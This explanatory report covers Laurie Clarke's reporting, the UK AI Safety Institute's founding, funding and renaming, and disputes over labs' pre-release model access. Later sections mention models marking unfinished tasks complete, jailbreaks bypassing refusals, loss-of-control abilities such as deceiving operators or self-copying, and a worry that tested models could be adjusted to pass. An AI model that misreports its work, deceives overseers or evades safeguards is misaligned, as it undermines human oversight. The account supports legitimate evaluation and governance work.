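# Laurie Clarke's reporting on the UK AI Safety Institute and access to frontier AI models

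## Who is Laurie Clarke, and what did Clarke report about Britain's AI safety policy?

Laurie Clarke is a technology journalist who joined Politico Europe in May 2023, as the British government was starting to treat the safety of advanced artificial intelligence as its responsibility. That September, Clarke published an article about the people shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans for AI, and critics of those plans have cited it since. The plans depend on whether a government can test powerful AI models if the companies that build them are free to refuse.

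A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The British government used much the same definition before it hosted a summit on the subject in November 2023. According to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, the government worried mainly that people would misuse such models or lose control of them. Frontier labs are the companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as help someone plan a cyberattack, or of how well its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Pre-deployment access means that a lab lets an outside body run such tests before the public gets the model. No British law required this access in 2023, so it depended on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces.

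The labs have most of the control over access to frontier models because they usually keep their best models on their own servers. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, attribute this to commercial concerns and fear of misuse, and they warn that outsiders may not get enough access to do important safety research. They suggest giving researchers the minimum access each kind of study needs, through an interface that lets them query a model without holding a copy of it, though the lab would still run the interface.

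Britain's official AI testing body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both institute names are abbreviated as AISI.

### Clarke's work before Politico

According to The Org's career profile, *Laurie Clarke*, Clarke worked at WIRED UK from July 2019 and at New Statesman Tech from February 2020 to the end of 2021, then freelanced before joining Politico. The New Statesman author page lists pieces on Facebook, European rules for big platforms and the environmental impact of data centres. AI regulation appears most often in Tech Monitor's *All articles by Laurie Clarke*, notably in two articles from 2021.

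One of Clarke's articles, in Tech Monitor, was about "soft law", the guidelines, principles and standards that companies agree to without any legal duty. Clarke reported on an Arizona State University database of 634 such programmes from 2001 to 2019. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019, and about 70% disclosed no means of enforcement. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, one of the researchers who built the database, told Clarke that organisations would abandon a programme once enforcing it stopped being in their interest. Angela Daly, a law academic at Strathclyde, said that industry sometimes uses ethics to look busy and so fend off regulation. Clarke also reported that soft law is quick and flexible, that governments write a good deal of it themselves (more than a third of the programmes came from the public sector), and that Gutierrez expected it to keep a central role for some time. The article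 appeared two years before any lab promised Britain access to its models, and it fairly describes the weakness of such a promise.

The other article, also in Tech Monitor, covered a British proposal to weaken or scrap Article 22 of the data protection rules inherited from the EU. Article 22 gives people a right to human review when software alone makes a significant decision about them, such as refusing a mortgage. The government hoped the change would boost innovation, but Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University, doubted it would because Article 22 covers so few decisions. The trade body techUK said industry had not been asking for its removal. Clarke also quoted Omer Tene, a privacy specialist, who thought human reviewers would rarely overrule the software anyway.

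### What Clarke wrote at Politico

One Politico article on British AI policy can be credited to Clarke with confidence. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the big technology companies, names Clarke in a footnote as the author of "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", dated 14 September 2023. ("Doomers" is slang for people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe.)

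No further reporting is documented as Clarke's. Politico reported in June 2023 that OpenAI and DeepMind would open their models to the British government. Clarke had joined Politico a few weeks earlier, but that doesn't show that Clarke wrote the story. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) also covered the promise that month, and noted that nobody yet knew what the companies had pledged to share. Politico's April 2024 story about labs withholding access has no documented link to Clarke either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, draws on Politico's reporting, but for the labs' approach to Sunak it cites Clarke's colleague Vincent Manancourt.

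The September article's title states most of its thesis, and its web address adds the words "pivot", "safety summit" and "effective altruism". Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) referred readers to it for concerns about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda, and about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that was working with the taskforce. Together, these point to the claim that people in American technology who feared an AI catastrophe, many of them close to effective altruism, had helped turn British policy towards extreme risks.

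Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes the movement, emphasizing its impartial calculations and what AlgorithmWatch considers a narrow view of human reason. Some of the movement's largest donors have paid for research on whether AI could cause human extinction.

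### Who influenced the government?

There is little dispute that British AI policy pivoted in 2023. The AI Now Institute uses the word "pivot" in its history of that policy, and Ritchie and colleagues, who have a different perspective because they favour a regulator for frontier AI, give a similar account. In a March 2023 white paper, the government called it premature to regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce began with £100 million and a brief that leaned towards building national capability and getting safe AI into wide use. By June, Sunak had announced the summit, moved the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge of it. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

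Why it happened is harder to settle. The most detailed case for outside influence came from The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, a month after Clarke's article. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) lists the Politico piece among its sources and goes through the taskforce's people one at a time:

- Paul Christiano, a taskforce researcher, had run a team at OpenAI until 2021 and founded ARC. He had also advised Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist grantmaker, at the time it gave OpenAI $30 million.
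- Matt Clifford, Sunak's joint representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company, Entrepreneur First, whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had founded a Montreal institute that took several million dollars from Google.
- David Krueger, the other researcher, had received grants from effective altruist funds that add up to about $2.3 million.

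The Byline Times article came out of the same investigation, so the two do not corroborate each other. They show that people on the taskforce had ties to labs and funders, but neither shows a member pressing for a decision that suited a former employer or a funder. The people listed also have differing interests, since a lab that wants to sell its models is unlikely to side with a donor who wants development slowed. Still, the government gave little detail on how it would handle conflicts of interest. The taskforce's first progress report said appointments would follow the department's normal policy, and when Byline Times asked what that meant in practice, the department did not reply.

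The evidence is better for the labs themselves. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one the next month. A New Statesman (2026) article adds that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. But a House of Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that Britain hold a summit on the ethics of AI, so the idea did not originate with the labs.

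Others had also raised effective altruism before Clarke. Five months earlier, *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (2023), published by the left-wing Novara Media, quoted a Cabinet Office source on a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres close to the movement. Orlowski (2023), writing from a very different political position, complained in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* that "tech-bro advisers" had persuaded ministers to believe a fiction, and pointed out that the 62-page national AI strategy of 2021 had covered existential risk in three paragraphs at the end.

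Those three paragraphs show how fast the official view changed, but much happened in between. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely. A prime minister with no effective altruists on staff might well have changed course too.

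### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The AI Now Institute used Clarke's article about who influenced Sunak to support a broader argument. In 2025, it wrote that existential concerns had often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI and had drawn attention away from passing new rules and enforcing existing laws, and it cited Clarke in a footnote to that sentence. AI Now then describes a speech that Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, gave in London on the first day of the summit. Harris called the existential threats profound, then discussed threats "currently causing harm", including faulty and discriminatory AI systems.

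AI Now then argues that interest in extreme risks brought governments closer to the industry, because most of the safety work that followed was voluntary and led by companies. When California proposed a narrow binding law for the largest developers in 2024, much of the industry fought it.

A news story about Downing Street cannot establish all of that. It may show who was advising Sunak, but not whether regulators on two continents enforced the law less as a result, and AI Now offers little evidence on that point. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises, including the claim that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, and examines whether the talk really caused each supposed effect. It also points out that many people who worry about extinction worry about present harms as well, and that their arguments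 add to the case for oversight now. In Britain, at least, near-term issues still received attention. A UK Parliament inquiry into large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, opened in 2023 with a promise to concentrate on "the here and now" and the next three years.

Some writers reject the choice between the two kinds of risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and says that responsible regulation has to deal with both. Its author is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Novara Media had listed among centres close to effective altruism, so the paper may do little to persuade critics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) also disputes the division between an ethics camp and a safety camp, though it grants that the extinction story is useful to companies.

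### The government's case

Sunak set out the government's reasons at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, highlighted the passage on humanity losing control of AI to a "superintelligence", with extinction as a possible result. Sunak also said that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and that even they did not fully understand what they had built. He argued that the state should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", as Ritchie and colleagues quote the speech. This argument for a public testing body applies just as much to a model that helps criminals break into computers as to one that escapes human control.

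It also explains why the government went outside for staff. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, assessed how ready the country's regulators were for AI and found too little expertise, poor coordination and tight resources. The government needed people who knew how to test frontier models, and in 2023 the obvious places to find them were the labs and the small research groups around them, many of which relied on effective altruist money. Ministers could have drawn on a wider range of views for the advisory roles, and The Citizens was right to ask why they had not. But excluding anyone with past ties to a lab from the technical posts would probably have left very few candidates.

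In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that government experts should query the labs' models to check the companies' claims, including Anthropic's. Clark also wanted them to run freely available models on their own machines and look for serious misuse, and imagined a government that would agree to a release only if its own experts could evaluate the model first. Clark has an interest in this advice, since a lab gains credibility when a state checks its work. Still, making a release depend on the government's agreement is much stricter than the voluntary system Britain adopted.

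The people most afraid of extinction again wanted more. *Taking control* (2023) said that even an "adequate" summit would have governments agree in principle to limit the further scaling-up of AI, to demand proof of safety before anyone developed or deployed very advanced systems, and to begin work on an international regime. Sunak told the Royal Society that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The summit produced a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and an agreement to work together on testing. If doomers were shaping Sunak's plans, they got their subject onto the agenda but almost none of the limits they wanted. The labs got a government tester with no legal power to demand a model. That outcome fits AI Now's complaint about voluntary, industry-led safety work better than it fits the title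 of Clarke's article.

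## How was the institute built, staffed and funded, and why was it renamed?

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, whose first job was to help Britain build and use AI. The UK government launched the taskforce in April 2023 with *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, which treated safety largely as a route to adoption, arguing that the public and business would need to trust AI before they took it up. insideHPC reprinted the announcement as *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023).

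The taskforce had no chair at first. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA, advised Sunak and the technology secretary on setting it up. Assured (2025) credits Clifford with helping to design it. Hogarth, who became chair in June, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

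By September the priorities had changed. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" with a mission to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. It took its new name the same day, 7 September, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the name reflected this role. The older aims survived for the moment, and techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* still lists finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability alongside safety research. It also notes the arrival of a director, Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Ilott ran the taskforce, while a technology investor was its public face.

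### What the institute was for

The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed it, explained the plan in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The institute kept only the safety part of the original brief, while the work on public-sector uses and national capability went to policy teams elsewhere in the department.

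DSIT gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The evaluations would start with four subjects:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, such as in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology
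- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy
- how well a system's safeguards and security hold up
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself

Sunak argued that companies should not mark their own homework. DSIT added that only governments could test for some national security risks, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. A company may know its model thoroughly without knowing which details of a weapons process matter most.

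According to the paper, the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe", and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It could warn ministers and companies about a dangerous model but had no power to block it. DSIT also accepted that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do.

### Staff and money

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). At the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled in capacity since the first progress report and had a combined 150 years of frontier AI research experience. Later reports give headcounts instead, and the most recent are in the annual report and accounts that DSIT (2026) published in July and on the AI Security Institute's website.

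| Date | Technical staff | Funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | – | £100 million to start the whole taskforce | UK government |
| June 2023 | 1 AI researcher in the department | – | AI Security Institute |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | – | AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | More than 100 | £240 million over four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | DSIT |
| November 2026 | More than 100 | £66 million per financial year | AI Security Institute |

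The staff figures cover only technical people. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its full staff is larger, but these sources do not give the total.

The £100 million and the £240 million both cover several years, and the first also paid for work that the institute never took on. Spread evenly over four years, £240 million comes to £60 million a year, a little less than the £66 million on the website. Both numbers could be right if spending varies from year to year, or the website may be out of date (in late November it still placed the institute in DSIT, which the government had broken up in July). Either way, the institute gets a small part of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for those four years, and ARIA gets five times as much as the institute.

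In 2023 DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. DSIT didn't specify the amount, so it's hard to say whether the government has fully kept the promise. The government has continued to fund the institute through a change of governing party, and the current settlement runs to 2030.

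Beyond its cash funding, the institute has priority access to the government's AI supercomputers, a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Without that access, it would have to rent computing power.

### Hiring on public-sector pay

The institute recruits from the same small pool as the labs and pays less. In June 2026 it advertised for a director at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 (Jobsgopublic, *Director AISI*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless judge that it has brought top technical talent into government (*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The institute tells recruits that they can test models before release, with plenty of computing power, and that ministers will read the results. In 2024 it also announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wants already live.

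The speed of hiring was an obstacle as well as pay. Civil service jobs normally go through open competition, which is slow, while AI researchers are used to starting work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the institute avoided this delay. The law lets the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 the Commission began a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people this way if the roles and the selection process stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the department's allowance, and has since offered the same arrangement to other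 bodies.

Many of these jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing with a 24-month appointment. A contract of that length may suit someone taking a break from industry, but it probably also means the institute has to keep recruiting to stay the same size.

Exemptions from open competition are also relevant to the 2023 complaints about conflicts of interest. The Commission publishes the exemptions it approves for more senior posts, so outsiders can see who received them, but publishing them doesn't settle whether a former lab employee should step aside when the institute tests that lab's model.

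### The change of name

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name fitted what most people would expect of such a body. He said its staff were scientists who would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control, and that they were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

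The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the practical changes. The institute got a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, and Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. But Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start.

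The government announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day, though it had little to do with testing. The Sovereign AI unit, a separate part of government, had negotiated it. The two sides would look at how Anthropic's Claude models could improve public services, help scientists and support economic growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would also continue to work with the institute on evaluations. The government was therefore courting a company while its own scientists tested that company's products, although the deal did not make the institute a customer of Anthropic. Ministers said they wanted more agreements of this kind.

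Critics saw the new name as a retreat. Assured reported experts' concern that the institute would no longer deal with bias or misinformation. Some also suspected that Britain was aligning itself with Washington, where the Trump administration disliked both AI regulation and government work on bias. The timing is consistent with this, as Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration earlier that week. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the United States did not rename its own AI Safety Institute until June.

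In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government answered that the name reflected what the institute already did and that work on bias would continue elsewhere in the department. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle repeated a warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

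The claim of continuity has some support. The tests that the institute described in May 2024, nine months before the change, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. None was about bias, although the founding document had listed bias and discrimination among the evaluation priorities. The institute seems to have dropped them before Kyle ruled them out.

The institute's later research still seems to cover some social harms. In November 2026, its website listed research areas including "human influence", which covers the use of AI to change people's views, and "societal resilience". The institute also features its large study of AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025. In that study, training models to be persuasive made them up to 51% more persuasive on political issues but also less accurate. Critics had expected the institute to drop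 misinformation, a closely related problem. Also in December 2025, the institute reported that nearly one in ten people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week.

Work on loss of control has continued too. In November 2026 the institute's leaders, de Zoete and Burnikell, set out their concerns to the new prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read part of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. The leaders wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations",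 with no reliable proof that these will work on more powerful systems.

The critics were right about bias and discrimination, which are missing from the institute's current list of research areas. Someone unfairly turned down for a job or a loan by an AI system is unlikely to get much help from it. The critics were wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about manipulation and other effects on society. Kyle's order to test models from everywhere has also had visible results. The institute found that two recent open models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

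### The move to the centre of government

Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, soon after taking office, and divided its work among other departments. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specifies the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, leads that office, according to Markson's (2026) *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*.

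The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, as the taskforce was in 2023. It also puts the institute beside a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, whose job is to direct the government's AI strategy and get more AI into public services. Lord Vallance chairs the new body, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names its head as Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 taskforce. An office that wants to spread AI quickly may not always welcome bad news about the models, but it has good reason to want that news early.

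Some peers worried about the disruption. Computer Weekly quoted one of them, the crossbencher Lionel Tarassenko, as saying that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, about as long as three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to make sure the institute kept its momentum.

Its leadership changed at about the same time. Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, is now director, and Nate Burnikell, who has been there since the beginning, is chief strategy officer. The research directors are Chris Summerfield, who also runs a laboratory at Oxford, and Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, left her full-time roles as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security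 Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay at the institute as vice-chair and advise the AI Taskforce on security. Hogarth is still chair and has now served under three prime ministers.

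## What access did the AI companies promise, and what did they give by the end of 2024?

The institute had no power to demand models, so before release it could test only what companies agreed to give it. Sunak announced two agreements in 2023, one in June and another at Bletchley Park in November. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading labs had not let the institute test their models before release. Some readers of that story looked for a written record of the broken promise and could not find one.

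### "Early or priority access"

The June agreement came out of Sunak's May meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got all three to agree that officials could test their latest models before release. No other country had reached such an agreement with the frontier labs.

The public heard about it on 12 June, when Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, named the three companies and said they had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This wording is looser than the private agreement that TIME describes. "Early" access suggests a model that the public doesn't have yet, but "priority" access could mean getting ahead of other customers for a model already on sale, and the "or" let a company choose. Sunak did not say which models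 he meant, how long before a launch the testers would get them, or whether a company would wait for the results.

Officials had negotiated the wording of Sunak's statement with the labs, so its vagueness was probably not accidental. The press tended to take the stronger meaning. For example, Hersey (2023) reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models* that the companies would share early versions of new models.

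### What a tester can learn from each kind of access

A small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the government had obtained. "Access" can mean several arrangements, and a tester can learn much more from some than from others.

With ordinary access, the tester sends questions to the model over the internet and gets the same answers a customer would, with the safeguards on. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester knows that the refusal worked that time but not whether the model could have answered. This matters because users often find ways (known as jailbreaks) to get round refusals.

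In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing, UK AISI asked for a "Helpful Only" version of each model, which has the safeguards removed, alongside the version the company planned to release. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). With this access, a tester can directly measure what the model is able to do, and separately measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

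The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, study its inner workings and alter it without the company watching. The government asked for weights in the summer of 2023, and the labs refused. TIME reports that the labs saw weights as their most valuable property, had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and feared that other governments would ask for them too. Officials soon found that they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake.

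Testing on a company's own servers raised a different worry, that a company whose staff could see the questions might adjust the model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the institute agreed not to type classified information into the models. Its testers used stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. Using stand-ins is sensible, but it weakens the government's argument that some tests need state secrets. Secret knowledge can still help a tester choose the right stand-in.

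How much testing UK AISI can do also depends on how early it gets access. It divides its testing into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Tests with more human effort take another week or two. The most thorough tests, in which experts try at length to get dangerous help from the model, can take several weeks. A company that opens its model to the institute three days before launch has technically given pre-deployment access, but it has ruled out most of this work. To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts the form of its reports before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but says it is an open question how similar the two models need to be.

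### The Bletchley plan

On 26 October 2023, Sunak spoke as if Britain had the access it needed, saying the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

The companies' own statements that week were more modest. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that it was working with the taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers", and that it was providing such access to one of its leading models. It did not say that the model was unreleased. OpenAI (2023) did not promise the British government any access in its summit statement. It wrote that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, and that outsiders used those models through an interface it controlled. But it also described letting the Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 before release, which showed that it could give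 an outside body early access.

The plan for testing with governments followed on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a "chair's statement", in which Britain, as host, recorded what the participants had agreed. It lists ten countries, the European Union and these companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants recognised the importance of testing the next generation of models together, and accepted that testing should happen before and after deployment.

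The text does not oblige companies to hand over unreleased models, and it specifies no model, date or type of access. The closest thing to a duty falls on governments, which accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place for frontier models "developed within their countries". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American, so on a plain reading the US government was mainly responsible for their models. Under the statement, governments also remain responsible for protecting their citizens wherever a model is in use, which gives Britain a reason to ask for a model but does not entitle it to receive one.

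Sunak (2023) described the outcome in stronger terms in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He spoke of a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The chair's statement does not mention privileged access. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called the agreement "historic" and quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed the new institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither promised it access to a model.

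Some reporters noted the agreement's limits straight away. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called it non-binding and said it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. The Independent described the agreement as voluntary for now. It reported Sunak's view that binding requirements would probably be needed eventually, but that moving quickly meant doing without laws.

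### Politico's story of April 2024

The institute's first milestone was to be ready for the models due in 2024. On 26 April that year, Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had given the institute access for pre-release testing. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March, also without letting the institute test them first. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that Google DeepMind was the only one of the four labs to have given pre-deployment access, and that the others had failed to uphold their commitments.

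Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American AI Safety Institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that the company was working with the British institute on how to do such testing, but called the testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

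Clegg had a point, because giving dozens of governments several weeks each with a model would delay launches, and the Bletchley text had pointed companies towards their home governments. But few governments could test a frontier model in April 2024, and the British and American institutes agreed that month to run at least one joint test. The American institute, which Meta was choosing, also had only about a tenth of the British one's budget. Early testing arguably matters more for Meta than for its rivals, because it publishes the weights of its Llama models and cannot take them back if someone finds a problem later.

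Clark faced a real practical difficulty, as the institute's later account of its testing tiers shows. But Clark had argued for government testing a year earlier, and Google DeepMind had apparently found a way to do it.

### Did the labs break a promise?

In an online discussion among people who follow AI safety, several readers doubted that the labs had broken a promise. One complained that the news reports never linked to the agreement. This reader found what seemed to be the Bletchley plan, but it contained no commitment by the companies to submit future models to the institute. The only other evidence the reader had seen was an ambiguous statement by Sunak, who had an incentive to overstate his success.

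This is right about the Bletchley text but less convincing about June, when Sunak said in public that three named companies had "committed" to something, in words the labs had helped to negotiate. TIME went further, later reporting that each chief executive had agreed at the May meeting to give access before release. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers to voluntary commitments "set forth" at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The company evidently thought it had committed to something at Bletchley, although the phrase doesn't show that this included British pre-release testing.

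The charge of breaking a promise therefore fits some companies better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have agreed privately to early testing, then let the government announce a vaguer commitment that they could have met without sharing an unreleased model. The case against Meta is weak because it was not part of the June announcement and was named only in the Bletchley statement, which did not require it to give Britain anything.

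Another participant replied that more than the wording mattered. The labs must have known, this participant argued, that people in government believed the labs had promised pre-release access, and people could fairly be disappointed in them if they said nothing. Others answered that a company has no duty to correct every rumour, and that contradicting a prime minister in the middle of negotiations would be awkward.

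I find the criticism stronger than the excuse in this case.

Hassabis and Amodei had lent their names to the press release that announced a "historic agreement" on testing before release. They could easily have clarified the terms in private, and the public credit was useful to them. Letting the misunderstanding stand was a fault, but a different one from breaking an agreed term. The government shares the blame because it announced more than it had in writing.

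One participant in the same discussion had heard privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the Politico story was very wrong. Google DeepMind was supposedly not the only lab sharing models before deployment, and the details were secret because the models were not yet out. This account has some support, since according to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, the institute was already conducting pre-deployment testing before Politico's story appeared. However, that could refer to Google DeepMind alone, because the institute tested its Gemini Ultra model before launch.

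Politico's account is the better supported of the two for models already released. Its sources were anonymous too, but there were four of them, and Clegg and Clark explained the lack of access on the record rather than denying it. The rival claim is second-hand, and nobody has since backed it up in public. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic or OpenAI was preparing to share its next model that April.

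Three weeks later, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, used the story to attack voluntary testing as a whole. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that it cited the failure of three of the four major developers to provide the "agreed" access, and argued that the voluntary system also affects which tests get written. Evaluators had told its researchers that current practice serves companies better than it serves the public or regulators, because companies care most about performance and about failures that would embarrass them. The institute concluded that testing means little unless someone has the legal power to block a release.

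Whether the labs agreed to give the institute pre-release access is disputed, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because if they never promised access, the institute was relying on even less than its critics thought.

### What the institute tested in 2024

The institute did not need special access for its first published results, in May 2024, because it tested five models that were already public. It did not name them. Computer Weekly reports that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and that some gave harmful answers even without much effort to get them. Several answered chemistry and biology questions at PhD level. They could solve basic to intermediate cybersecurity challenges, but failed at longer tasks that required planning, and their output sometimes marked unfinished steps as complete.

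Access before release improved in the second half of the year. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, and TIME identifies three that it tested before their public launches:

- Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant risks that were not already known, according to two people with knowledge of the test
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- OpenAI's o1

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the tests in documents published with the models. TIME reports tests of "at least three" models, so there may have been more, but none of the three was Meta's.

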